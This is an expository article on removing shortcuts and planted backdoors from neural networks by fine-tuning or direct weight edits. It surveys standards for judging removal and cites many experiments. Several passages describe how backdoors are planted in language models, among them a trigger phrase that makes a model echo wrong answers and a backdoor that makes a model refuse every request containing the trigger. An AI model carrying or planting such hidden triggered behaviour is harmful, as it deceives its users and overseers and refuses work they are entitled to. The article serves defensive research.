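# Fine-tuning and direct weight editing as ways to remove unwanted learned behaviour from neural networks

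## Shortcuts, backdoors and the two kinds of repair

Fine-tuning and direct weight editing are two ways to remove an unwanted behaviour from a trained neural network without building it again. The behaviour may be an accident of the training data, as when a medical classifier relies on a coloured patch in the photograph, or someone may have planted it. Fine-tuning trains the network further on suitable examples. Weight editing calculates a change to some of the network's internal numbers and applies it directly.

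Those internal numbers are the weights, which are arranged in layers. Each layer typically multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. They vary with the network's input, while the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. For each of many batches, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure doesn't check whether the network reaches a right answer for a good reason, so any pattern in the data that lowers the loss may end up in the weights.

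### A shortcut in skin images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Much of the literature calls it a spurious correlation, which *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes as a misleading heuristic that works on most training examples but does not generalise.

A well-studied case comes from the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which researchers use to train skin cancer classifiers. Some of its photographs show colour calibration charts, which appear as coloured elliptical patches. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none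 of the malignant ones, so within this collection a patch always indicates a benign lesion, although it has nothing to do with the skin.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had already used heat maps to show that the patches influence the predictions of a network trained on these images. Nauta and colleagues measured the effect on diagnosis by training a standard image classifier and then altering the test images. When they digitally painted skin over the patches in benign images, 21.1% of the predictions changed to malignant. Pasting patches into malignant images caused the more dangerous errors. Of the malignant images the classifier had previously got right, 69.5% were now classified as benign, and the share of malignant lesions it caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. *S²COPE* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer classifier built on a vision-language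 model, where inserting a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images it had previously got right.

### A backdoor in a language model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants through training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or phrase, called the trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small open language models to answer questions about capital cities. In many of the questions the user suggests an answer, and the model learns to give the correct capital regardless. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then poisoned one in eight training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and making the target answer agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. A model trained on this mixture still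 answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes first. It follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all triggered prompts and answers about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly, the same as without the poisoning.

The planted behaviour can be much worse than flattery. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, give hostile language and malicious code as examples. They consider the risk particularly relevant to models with publicly available weights, because people who download them usually cannot inspect the training data.

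### How the two faults differ

A shortcut usually helps accuracy on data that resemble the training data. On the unaltered test images, the skin classifier of Nauta and colleagues recognised 99.9% of the benign lesions that had a patch beside them, but only 53.7% of those without one. With the patches painted over, it still recognised 78.8% of the first group, so the patch does not explain the whole gap, and those photographs were probably easier to begin with. The patch does explain the fall from 99.9% to 78.8%, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished that contribution from skill at recognising benign lesions.

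A backdoor causes wrong answers, but only on inputs that an ordinary test set does not contain. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines backdoors and shortcuts in a way that reflects this difference. A backdoored classifier gives a triggered image the attacker's label, whereas a classifier that relies on a shortcut feature may well give an image the correct label, but for the wrong reason.

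Planting a backdoor also barely reduces accuracy on clean inputs, which helps to explain why owners fail to notice it. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated this exactly for a simplified classifier. Their attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the examples in one class and flips their labels. Accuracy on clean inputs then changes only by a term of order π², which is one in ten thousand when π is 1%. The effect of order π cancels out because it moves one clean class towards the decision boundary and the other away from it by the same amount.

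Shortcuts also tend to be active more often than backdoors. The patches are present in nearly half of the benign images, while hardly anyone types "Quartz ledger:" by chance. This difference is not part of the definition, however. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of images from one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. For some patterns, one to three such images were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class. A natural shortcut could presumably be as rare, and as hard to notice, as a planted trigger.

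Naturally occurring features can also act as backdoor triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A hat then worked as a trigger, pushing predictions on other images towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball acts as a trigger for the "tennis ball" class without any tampering. They concluded that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly treats triggers as spurious features that an adversary has added.

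In both backdoors and shortcuts, a feature of the input causes an unwanted output, so a method that breaks this link for a backdoor trigger might also break it for a shortcut such as a patch. What the model's owner is likely to know about the fault still depends on its origin.

### Fine-tuning and weight edits

Both repairs replace a weight matrix W of the network with W + ΔW, but they compute ΔW differently.

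Fine-tuning resumes gradient training from the existing weights. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) stresses that this adjusts a single set of parameters that all of the model's objectives share, so a correction to one behaviour can disturb others. What the training achieves depends heavily on the examples, and two versions need separate names:

- Clean fine-tuning uses ordinary, correctly labelled examples that do not contain the trigger or shortcut. For Khilar's model, these would be plain questions about capitals with correct answers.
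- Overwrite fine-tuning uses examples that do contain the trigger or shortcut, paired with the correct answer. Here the question about Peru would begin with "Quartz ledger:" and the target would be Lima.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) proposed the method for language models and gave it its second name. It rejects training the model away from the bad response, because the triggered prompt also contains a legitimate question and such training could weaken the link between that question and its proper answer.

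A weight edit is a change to selected weights, computed to alter one behaviour without general further training. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), much of the work on language models has concerned facts. An influential method called ROME rewrites a single factual association by making a rank-one edit to one module in the middle of the network. A rank-one edit adds the outer product of two vectors to one weight matrix, so that one internal pattern gives a new output. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues apply rank-one edits to backdoors and shortcuts in image classifiers. Kim and colleagues instead use direction deletion. They estimate a direction in activation space associated with the backdoor, then change the weights so that the edited layers can no longer produce output along it.

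Fine-tuning confined to one layer lies between the two repairs. It picks a location, as an edit does, but finds the change by gradient training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that this approach does not deserve its poor reputation. Earlier implementations trained on each fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts instead raised one such method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% on 1,000 facts. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), training a single layer's output matrix improved on the untuned model in all three test domains but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in each. Both studies add knowledge to a model, so they are only indirect evidence about removing behaviour. A newer idea, which *Bench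 the Weights* (2026) cites in several versions, is to have a language model write the changes to another network's weights.

### Remedies of other kinds

Retraining from scratch discards the old weights. It requires the original data or a substitute, a way to clean those data, and a full training run. It may also fail to remove the unwanted behaviour completely. Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in their training images and trained a new classifier on the result. Pasting a patch into malignant images still changed 33.5% of the correct diagnoses to benign, possibly because the new classifier had never seen a patch and responded to it unpredictably. In *S²COPE*, filtering the training images and retraining lowered the error rate from 74.9% to 59.9%. Both studies kept feature layers from an earlier model and trained only the final stage, so neither fully retrained from scratch.

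Input filtering tries to catch suspicious inputs before they reach the network. It does not change the network, so any triggered input that the filter misses will still produce the unwanted behaviour.

A defender can also change the activations while the model runs, for instance by pushing them away from the pattern associated with the backdoor. Kim and colleagues point out that interventions during use add computation to every response and often need a second, clean model for comparison. The weights stay the same, so anyone who receives a copy of them without the intervention also receives the backdoor.

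### A toy model and two measures

A model with two weights is enough to follow the arithmetic of both repairs. Its output is

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 3).

The first input, x₁, is the feature that should decide the answer. The second, x₂, is 1 if the trigger or shortcut is present and 0 otherwise. An ordinary input is (1, 0) and a triggered input is (1, 1), and the correct output for both is 1.

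| Input | Calculation | Model's output | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 1·1 + 3·0 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered (1, 1) | 1·1 + 3·1 | 4 | 1 |

The excess of 3 comes entirely from w₂. A repair has to turn the 4 into a 1 and leave the first output alone.

The same numbers show how a shortcut can go unnoticed. Suppose a positive output means "benign" and x₂ marks a coloured patch. A benign lesion with a patch scores 4, which is too high but still gives the right diagnosis. A malignant lesion with x₁ = −1 scores −1 without a patch but 2 with one, so the patch makes the network misdiagnose it as benign.

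Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri study linear models much like those of Seddik and Seddik. These toy models can show what a given change to the weights does, but they give little indication of how hard the right change is to find in a real network, where the unwanted feature overlaps with legitimate ones and passes through many layers.

Two measures describe a model before and after a repair. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger or shortcut feature. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If an output of 4 counts as the backdoor behaviour, the toy model scores 100% on both measures. Khilar computed each measure on 96 prompts, so one prompt changes the result by about one percentage point.

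Papers define attack success rate differently. For classifiers, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) computes it only on inputs that the model originally classified correctly and did not already assign to the attacker's target class. Otherwise, a photograph of a dog would count as a success for an attack whose target is "dog". The paper also records how often the unwanted behaviour appears on clean inputs, because an increase after a repair means the repair has introduced a new fault. In work on harmful requests, "attack success rate" can mean the share of such requests that the model does not refuse, with no trigger involved.

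A shortcut has no attacker, so strictly speaking it has no attack success rate. The nearest equivalent is the share of correct diagnoses that change when the patch is added to the image, which Nauta and colleagues reported as 69.5%.

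## What counts as removing a behaviour

An attack success rate of zero shows that a backdoor did not appear on the inputs someone tested. Whether the repair removed the backdoor depends on what removal means, and the literature uses four main standards. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Absence: the behaviour no longer appears on known triggers.
2. Invariance: changing the trigger or shortcut feature does not change the model's loss.
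3. Resistance to relearning: the behaviour does not return quickly when someone retrains the model on a few bad examples.
4. Equivalence: the model matches one that never learned the behaviour.

A model can meet some of these standards and still be useless, so the owner also needs to specify what the repair must preserve.

### Absence on known triggers

The test for whether a behaviour has been removed is the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger still produces the behaviour. This test cannot rule out a second trigger because, as Khilar points out, the only way to find an unknown trigger phrase by testing is to guess it.

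Even when the trigger is known, an edit can reduce attack success to zero by damaging the classifier's normal behaviour. Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, edited a backdoored classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Attack success fell from 94.5% to 0%, but accuracy on ordinary images of the attacker's target class also fell to 0%. The classifier had apparently stopped using that label, so no trigger could produce it. Overall clean accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 65.5%, because the other nine classes made up most of the test set. A short round of fine-tuning raised accuracy on the target class to 42.1%, but attack success also rose, to 9.8%.

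A trigger can also keep misleading the model in a new way. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels. If someone sticks a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a household object, CLIP may classify the object as an iPod. Fine-tuning on one corrected image, such as a labelled teapot, fixed many of these errors but could teach the model to associate the written word with that image's class. Such a model passes the absence test because the word no longer produces the answer "iPod", but the word still affects its answers.

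### Invariance to the feature

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, give a definition that covers this case. They treat each input as the product of independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value α and leaves the others alone. A model f with weights θ is invariant to interventions on factor i if

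L(f(D; θ)) = average over α of L(f(Dᵢ(α); θ)),

where L is the loss, D is the dataset and Dᵢ(α) is the same dataset with factor i set to α. In other words, scrambling the factor costs the model nothing.

Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. A classifier that uses backgrounds and one that uses shapes may be equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but they are not mechanistically similar. A repair that removes a shortcut must therefore produce a model mechanistically different from the original.

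To test for invariance, Lubana and colleagues add a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depends on the correct label. A network can then learn to use the picture, the box or both. They measure accuracy on four versions of the test set, where two idealised classifiers would score as follows:

| Test images | Classifier that uses only the picture | Classifier that uses only the box |
|---|---|---|
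| Box absent | High | Low |
| Box present, in the position that matches the label | High | High |
| Box in a random position | High | About 10% (chance) |
| Box kept, but picture replaced at random | About 10% (chance) | High |

In the last row, the correct answer is the label the box indicates, so a high score is bad. The last two rows are needed because a network may recognise pictures well when there is no box and still follow the box when there is one, as many of the fine-tuned networks in the experiments did.

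Scores with and without a shortcut pattern should be high as well as equal. Yang and colleagues expect a reliable classifier to be about equally accurate on both kinds of image. One of the repairs they compared shrank the gap in the affected class from 5.58 percentage points to 0.23, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.42% to 16.89%, and accuracy on images with the pattern was only 17.12%. The repaired classifier is nearly invariant to the pattern but useless for that class. Similarly, a network that gives every image the same label is invariant to everything. Both classifiers would fail the four test sets, which also require high accuracy when the box is absent.

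Demanding invariance to a feature can also be wrong, because the feature may be a shortcut for one class and proper evidence for another. Santurkar and colleagues edited an image classifier to treat snowy roads like ordinary roads, so that it would recognise vehicles in snow. But snow may be a legitimate clue for a class such as "ski". Accuracy on the 246 test images that contained snow fell by only three images, from 92.27% to 91.05%. They still warn that the edit may be inappropriate if some classes cannot be recognised without snow.

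Similarly, in the iPod case, the model should ignore the written word but still recognise the device. Household objects with the word attached test only whether the model ignores the word, so the owner also needs to test it on ordinary photographs of iPods. Some of the fine-tuned models lost accuracy on those photographs.

### Preserving ordinary behaviour

For language models, Kim and colleagues state the aim of a repair as two conditions. Let p_θ(· | x) be the probabilities that the backdoored model θ assigns to the possible responses to a prompt x. Let τ(x) be the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and θ′ the repaired model. Then

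p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x) and p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x).

The left condition requires the repaired model to answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and the right one requires its ordinary answers to keep the same distribution. Both compare the repaired model with the backdoored model without its trigger, because the defender in this setting has no copy of the model from before the poisoning.

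Together, the conditions imply invariance to the trigger, meaning that the repaired model responds in about the same way with and without it. They also exclude the 17% classifier, because its ordinary answers changed drastically.

Kim and colleagues measure the change in ordinary answers with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For triggered prompts they report the attack success rate, which is a looser check than requiring the model to answer as if the trigger were absent. A repaired model that answered a triggered prompt with nonsense would not meet that requirement, but the attack would still count as a failure.

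One of Kim and colleagues' backdoors makes the model refuse any request that contains the trigger. Inside the model, this refusal looks much like the refusals of harmful requests that the owner wants to keep. A repair could bring attack success to zero by leaving the model unable to refuse anything, and the result would pass the absence test and probably the invariance test. The preservation conditions correctly rule out this repair, because they require the model to answer harmless requests that contain the trigger and refuse harmful ones, as it would without the trigger. But this works only if the test prompts include harmful requests. On harmless prompts alone, the KL divergence could stay near zero while the model lost its ability to refuse, so Kim and colleagues count harmful responses separately.

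The conditions fit shortcuts less well, because the ordinary behaviour may need correcting too. The skin classifier recognises benign lesions poorly when they have no coloured patch, and there is little reason to preserve that. Its score on benign lesions with a patch is inflated, and a successful repair should lower it. A fall in accuracy on the original test set therefore does not always mean that the repair has damaged the model.

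### Resistance to relearning

The tests described so far measure only a model's outputs, and a repair may block a behaviour while leaving most of what produces it in the weights. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) test for this by retraining repaired image classifiers on 1,000 images for five epochs, or passes through the data. A few of the images are backdoored, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, and the rest are ordinary. They retrain a clean model, which never had the backdoor, in the same way. A clean model should not be able to learn the backdoor from so few backdoored images, so if attack success rises quickly only in the repaired model, some of the backdoor probably survived the repair.

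A small change to the toy model shows how this can happen. The weight w₂ becomes a product a·b, where b responds to the trigger and a passes that response to the output. The backdoored model has a = 1 and b = 3, so a triggered input still gives 1 + 3 = 4. Setting a to 0 repairs it. A model that never learned the backdoor might have a = 0 and b = 0.1. The repaired model and this one both give the right output of 1 on the triggered input. Each is then trained for one step towards the bad output of 4, with half the squared error as the loss, a step size of 0.1 and w₁ held fixed. The step raises a by 0.1 × 3 × b and leaves b unchanged.

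| Model | Triggered output before | a after one step | Triggered output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired (b = 3) | 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Never backdoored (b = 0.1) | 1 | 0.03 | 1.003 |

Before the retraining step, the two models give identical outputs on every input, so no test of outputs could distinguish them.

Fast relearning means little without a suitable comparison model, because a repaired model has usually had extra training, which might itself make it learn faster. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for individual associations. The model relearned old associations faster than it learned new ones with the same exposure. Cases where it had first learned a competing wrong answer showed no consistent advantage, although two of the three confidence intervals allowed an effect in either direction. This suggests that the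 faster relearning came from having learned the particular association before.

How much relearning matters depends on how the model will be used. If the owner keeps the weights private and never trains them again, dormant traces of the behaviour may do no harm. But Min and colleagues point out that people often fine-tune repaired models for new purposes, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

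### Equivalence to a model that never learned

The strictest standard comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it by comparison with retraining. Suppose a model was trained on a dataset D, and F is the part of D to be forgotten. Training involves random choices, so retraining on D without F could produce many different models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if the repaired model's weights follow the same probability distribution. A common approximate version requires, for every set S of possible weights,

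Pr[repaired model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match, and exact unlearning has both at zero. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the only known way to achieve that for models such as neural networks is to retrain at least part of the model from scratch. Fine-tuning and weight edits can therefore aim only for an approximation.

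Many researchers judge removal by comparing models' behaviour instead of their weights. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, want a repaired model to perform like one retrained on clean data when both are tested on clean and poisoned inputs. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) uses the term "weak unlearning" for methods that match only the final activations, and warns that these methods cannot guarantee anything about the internal parameters. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines the comparison as a game in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

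The owner must also decide which data the reference model should never have seen. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing the influence of known examples is different from removing a behaviour. If the owner has found only half of the poisoned examples, a model retrained without that half may still learn the backdoor from the rest. When the goal is to remove the behaviour, the reference model must be trained without any examples of it. For a backdoor, the set of examples is at least well defined, even if the owner cannot find all of them. For the skin classifier, the set would include nearly 8,900 photographs of benign lesions, which are useful training data apart from the patches.

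Retraining a large model for comparison is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as the last version of the model saved before training on the bad data, if researchers state them openly. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the retrained model as the field's de facto gold standard but, as its title indicates, favours focusing on controlling outputs. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient in practice, but they object to calling it unlearning because a model can stop giving an answer while the influence of the data remains.

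### Which standards imply which

Invariance implies absence only if the model is also accurate. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong, and adding the trigger does not change its error rate. Then the attacker's label can appear on at most 5% of triggered images from other classes, because each such label is an error. But a network that always gives the attacker's label is also invariant, and its attack success rate is 100%. The model that learned to associate the word "iPod" with a teapot shows that absence does not imply invariance.

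Neither absence nor invariance implies resistance to relearning. The repaired toy model meets both standards, as well as the preservation conditions, but recovers nearly all of its backdoor in one step. For the same reason, matching the outputs of a model that never learned the behaviour is not enough. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) examines this by training two kinds of network to imitate a model that never learned the unwanted material, one starting from random weights and the other from an ordinary pretrained model. It then tests both for relearning.

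Equivalence in the weights implies resistance to relearning, because the result of further training depends only on the starting weights and the training procedure. If the backdoor returns quickly in 2% of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 it can return quickly in at most about 3.2% of repaired models. Resistance to relearning does not imply equivalence, however. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class with a model retrained without it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the class than the retrained one did, so these models resisted relearning but did not match the reference.

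Equivalence does not guarantee invariance. A model that has never seen a feature may still react to it, as the partly retrained skin classifier of Nauta and colleagues did to pasted patches. A repaired model that matched such a model perfectly would have the same fault. The owner may therefore need to test invariance to a shortcut directly, even when a retrained model is available for comparison.

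## How fine-tuning changes a learned behaviour, and when it does not

Fine-tuning moves a weight only if the loss on the training examples depends on that weight. The toy model with weights (1, 3) shows what follows from this. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is

(output − target) × (the input that the weight multiplies),

and each training step subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the weight.

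### Three training sets for the toy model

Clean fine-tuning uses only the ordinary input (1, 0). The weight w₂ multiplies the second input, which is 0, so its gradient is 0 however large the error is, and w₂ stays at 3 no matter how long the owner trains. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight, including w₂, slightly at each step. But with a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, halving w₂ would take about 69,000 steps.

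Suppose the owner instead trains only on the triggered input (1, 1), with the correct target of 1. The model's output is 4, so the error is 3. Both inputs are 1, so both weights have a gradient of 3 and fall at the same rate until they add up to 1, at (−0.5, 1.5). The triggered output is now right, but the ordinary output is −0.5, because half of the correction went to w₁, which was already correct.

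Training on both inputs together solves this. The ordinary input requires w₁ = 1, and the triggered input then requires w₂ = 0.

| Training examples | Final weights | Ordinary output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary only | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Triggered only, with correct target | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In the mixed training, with a step size of 0.1 and the two losses added together, the ordinary output falls from 1 to about 0.14 in the first eight steps before recovering. Stopping at that point would leave a weaker backdoor but a badly damaged model. After 100 steps, the weights are about (0.97, 0.04).

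### Shared weights

In the toy model, the trigger has its own weight. In a real network, different features share many weights, so training on clean data can change the response to a trigger even though no training example contains the trigger.

For example, suppose the toy model has a third weight c, which starts at 1 and multiplies the whole output, giving c·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). If the target output for the ordinary examples is 0.9 and training reaches it by lowering c to 0.9, the triggered output falls from 4 to 3.6, although w₂ is still 3. If the target were 1.1 and training raised c to match, the triggered output would rise to 4.4. Clean training therefore disturbs the backdoor only as a side effect, and may strengthen it.

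Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, prove that when a two-layer linear network is fine-tuned on few examples, training both layers can do worse than training only the first. The second layer changes to fit the new examples and may then no longer suit the first layer's output on inputs those examples did not cover. In their proof the network loses useful knowledge this way, but a network could presumably lose a backdoor the same way.

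Features seem to overlap extensively. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that image networks represent a picture's contents in such an entangled way that fine-tuning on a new task adjusts most of the parameters. In language models, Kim and colleagues find that a backdoor's activation direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests.

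How much of a backdoor this disturbance removes varies greatly. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning kept clean accuracy high in backdoored speech models but failed to reduce attack success. Results for image classifiers differ even under the same attack. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested fine-tuning in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite. Fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 1.5% and brought the rate to 5% or below in all 11 models. In their own set-up, fine-tuning at the same settings left a rate of 37% and succeeded in only one of eight models. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the network and the share of poisoned images, and Xu and colleagues do not establish which difference matters.

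### Straight lines between networks

Lubana and colleagues offer a geometric account of when fine-tuning leaves a behaviour in place. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and consider the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss L on the dataset never rises above a straight interpolation between its values at the two ends:

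L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(θ₁) + t·L(θ₂).

If the loss does rise above it somewhere, there is a loss barrier between the networks.

A model with output a·b·x gives a simple example of a barrier. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce it, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs 0. The two settings compute the same function, so a barrier alone does not show that two networks work differently. Real networks have similar symmetries, because reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing the outputs. Lubana and colleagues therefore also look for the ordering that best aligns the two networks before they test for a barrier.

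They conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for such symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning they are invariant to different changes in the input. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments for other networks.

Two networks can be linearly connected and still differ in whether they respond to the trigger, as the original toy model shows. On ordinary inputs, every point on the line from (1, 3) to (1, 0) gives the right output, but only (1, 0) ignores the trigger. If a fine-tuned network is still linearly connected to the original, that is therefore a warning that the shortcut may have survived, but the owner has to test the network to find out.

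Lubana and colleagues trained two standard types of image network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small box whose position indicated the label, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on photographs without boxes. At small and medium learning rates (training step sizes), the fine-tuned networks usually stayed linearly connected to the originals and responded to altered images in much the same way. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the fine-tuned networks and the originals, and the fine-tuned networks ignored the box.

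Networks trained with a box in every image were an exception. They had learned almost nothing about the photographs, so fine-tuning had to build new features, and a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate.

### Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images

For the main comparison in the same work, which dates from 2022 and appeared in 2023, Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. Between 60% and 90% of the images had a box. They kept back 2,500 clean images, without boxes, for each repair to use. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for networks trained with boxes in 60% of the images, and for a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images.

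| Method | No box | Box matches label | Box in random position | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

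After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate of 0.01, the network recognised 75.7% of photographs without a box, so it could clearly use the picture. But adding a box in a random position reduced its accuracy to 23.6%. When the box was the only useful information, the network still gave the label the box indicated 83.4% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. An owner who tested only on images without a box would not have noticed that the network still responded to it.

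Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, cost 1.6 points of accuracy on images without a box and almost eliminated the reliance on it. The training loss is the sum of three terms:

1. The classification loss on the clean images, which teaches the network the correct labels.
2. A barrier loss. At each step the program picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones, and measures the loss L there on images with boxes. The term is |1 − L|, so training pushes the loss at that point towards 1 and the new network ends up on the far side of a barrier. The target of 1 is needed because the loss could otherwise grow without limit.
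3. An invariance loss. For each class, the program averages the activations just before the final layer, separately for images with and without boxes. The term is the squared distance between the two averages, itself averaged over the classes.

The barrier term requires the network to change how it works, but does not specify the change. Without the invariance term, a network can create a barrier by learning to treat the box as evidence against the label it indicates. This happened in a test where the shortcut was a picture of clothing joined to each photograph. When 70% of the training images had matching clothing pictures, the repaired network scored 74.6% without the clothing picture and 28.2% with the matching one.

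The comparison is somewhat uneven because the barrier and invariance terms both use labelled images with boxes, which ordinary fine-tuning never receives. Ordinary fine-tuning here is like the toy model that trains only on (1, 0). The comparison does not include overwrite fine-tuning, which would train on images with misleading boxes and correct labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clean fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place, but not that fine-tuning in general does.

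Tests that drop individual terms also give mixed evidence on how much the barrier contributes. On CIFAR-10, the method without its barrier term still scored 69.3% with random boxes, so most of the improvement over 23.6% did not depend on the barrier. The barrier mattered more on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where accuracy with a random box was 36.4% with the term and 17.5% without it. The full method was also less successful on this dataset. After training with boxes in 90% of the images, the repaired network still gave the label indicated by the box alone 46.0% of the time. Path-Aware Minimization, a later backdoor repair by Min and colleagues, makes similar use of the path between two networks.

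### The role of the learning rate

Fine-tuning on clean data disturbs the shared weights more when the learning rate is higher. In the experiment with 2,500 clean images, the medium rate did slightly better than the small one when 60% of the training images had boxes. When 90% had boxes, accuracy with a random box was 49.6% at the medium rate and 15.3% at the small one.

Lubana and colleagues also tried a larger learning rate, but left the results out of their comparison. It made the networks suitably insensitive to the box, but their accuracy on images without one was often poor. They explain that fine-tuning at such a rate becomes much like training from scratch, which reached only 47.5% accuracy with so few images. Raising the rate to remove the shortcut therefore risks losing the useful features too, whereas a low rate preserves both.

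### Retraining the last layer

Another way to protect useful features is to freeze most of the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a decision. They train the new layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

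They argue that the network has usually learned the right features but gives them too little weight. They test this on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training images the background matches the type of bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the classifier does worst.

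Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94% on the bird type it recognised less well. It had learned what the birds looked like, but the background often outweighed this in its predictions.

For the standard training set, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops using a feature that usually predicts the right label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender acts as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

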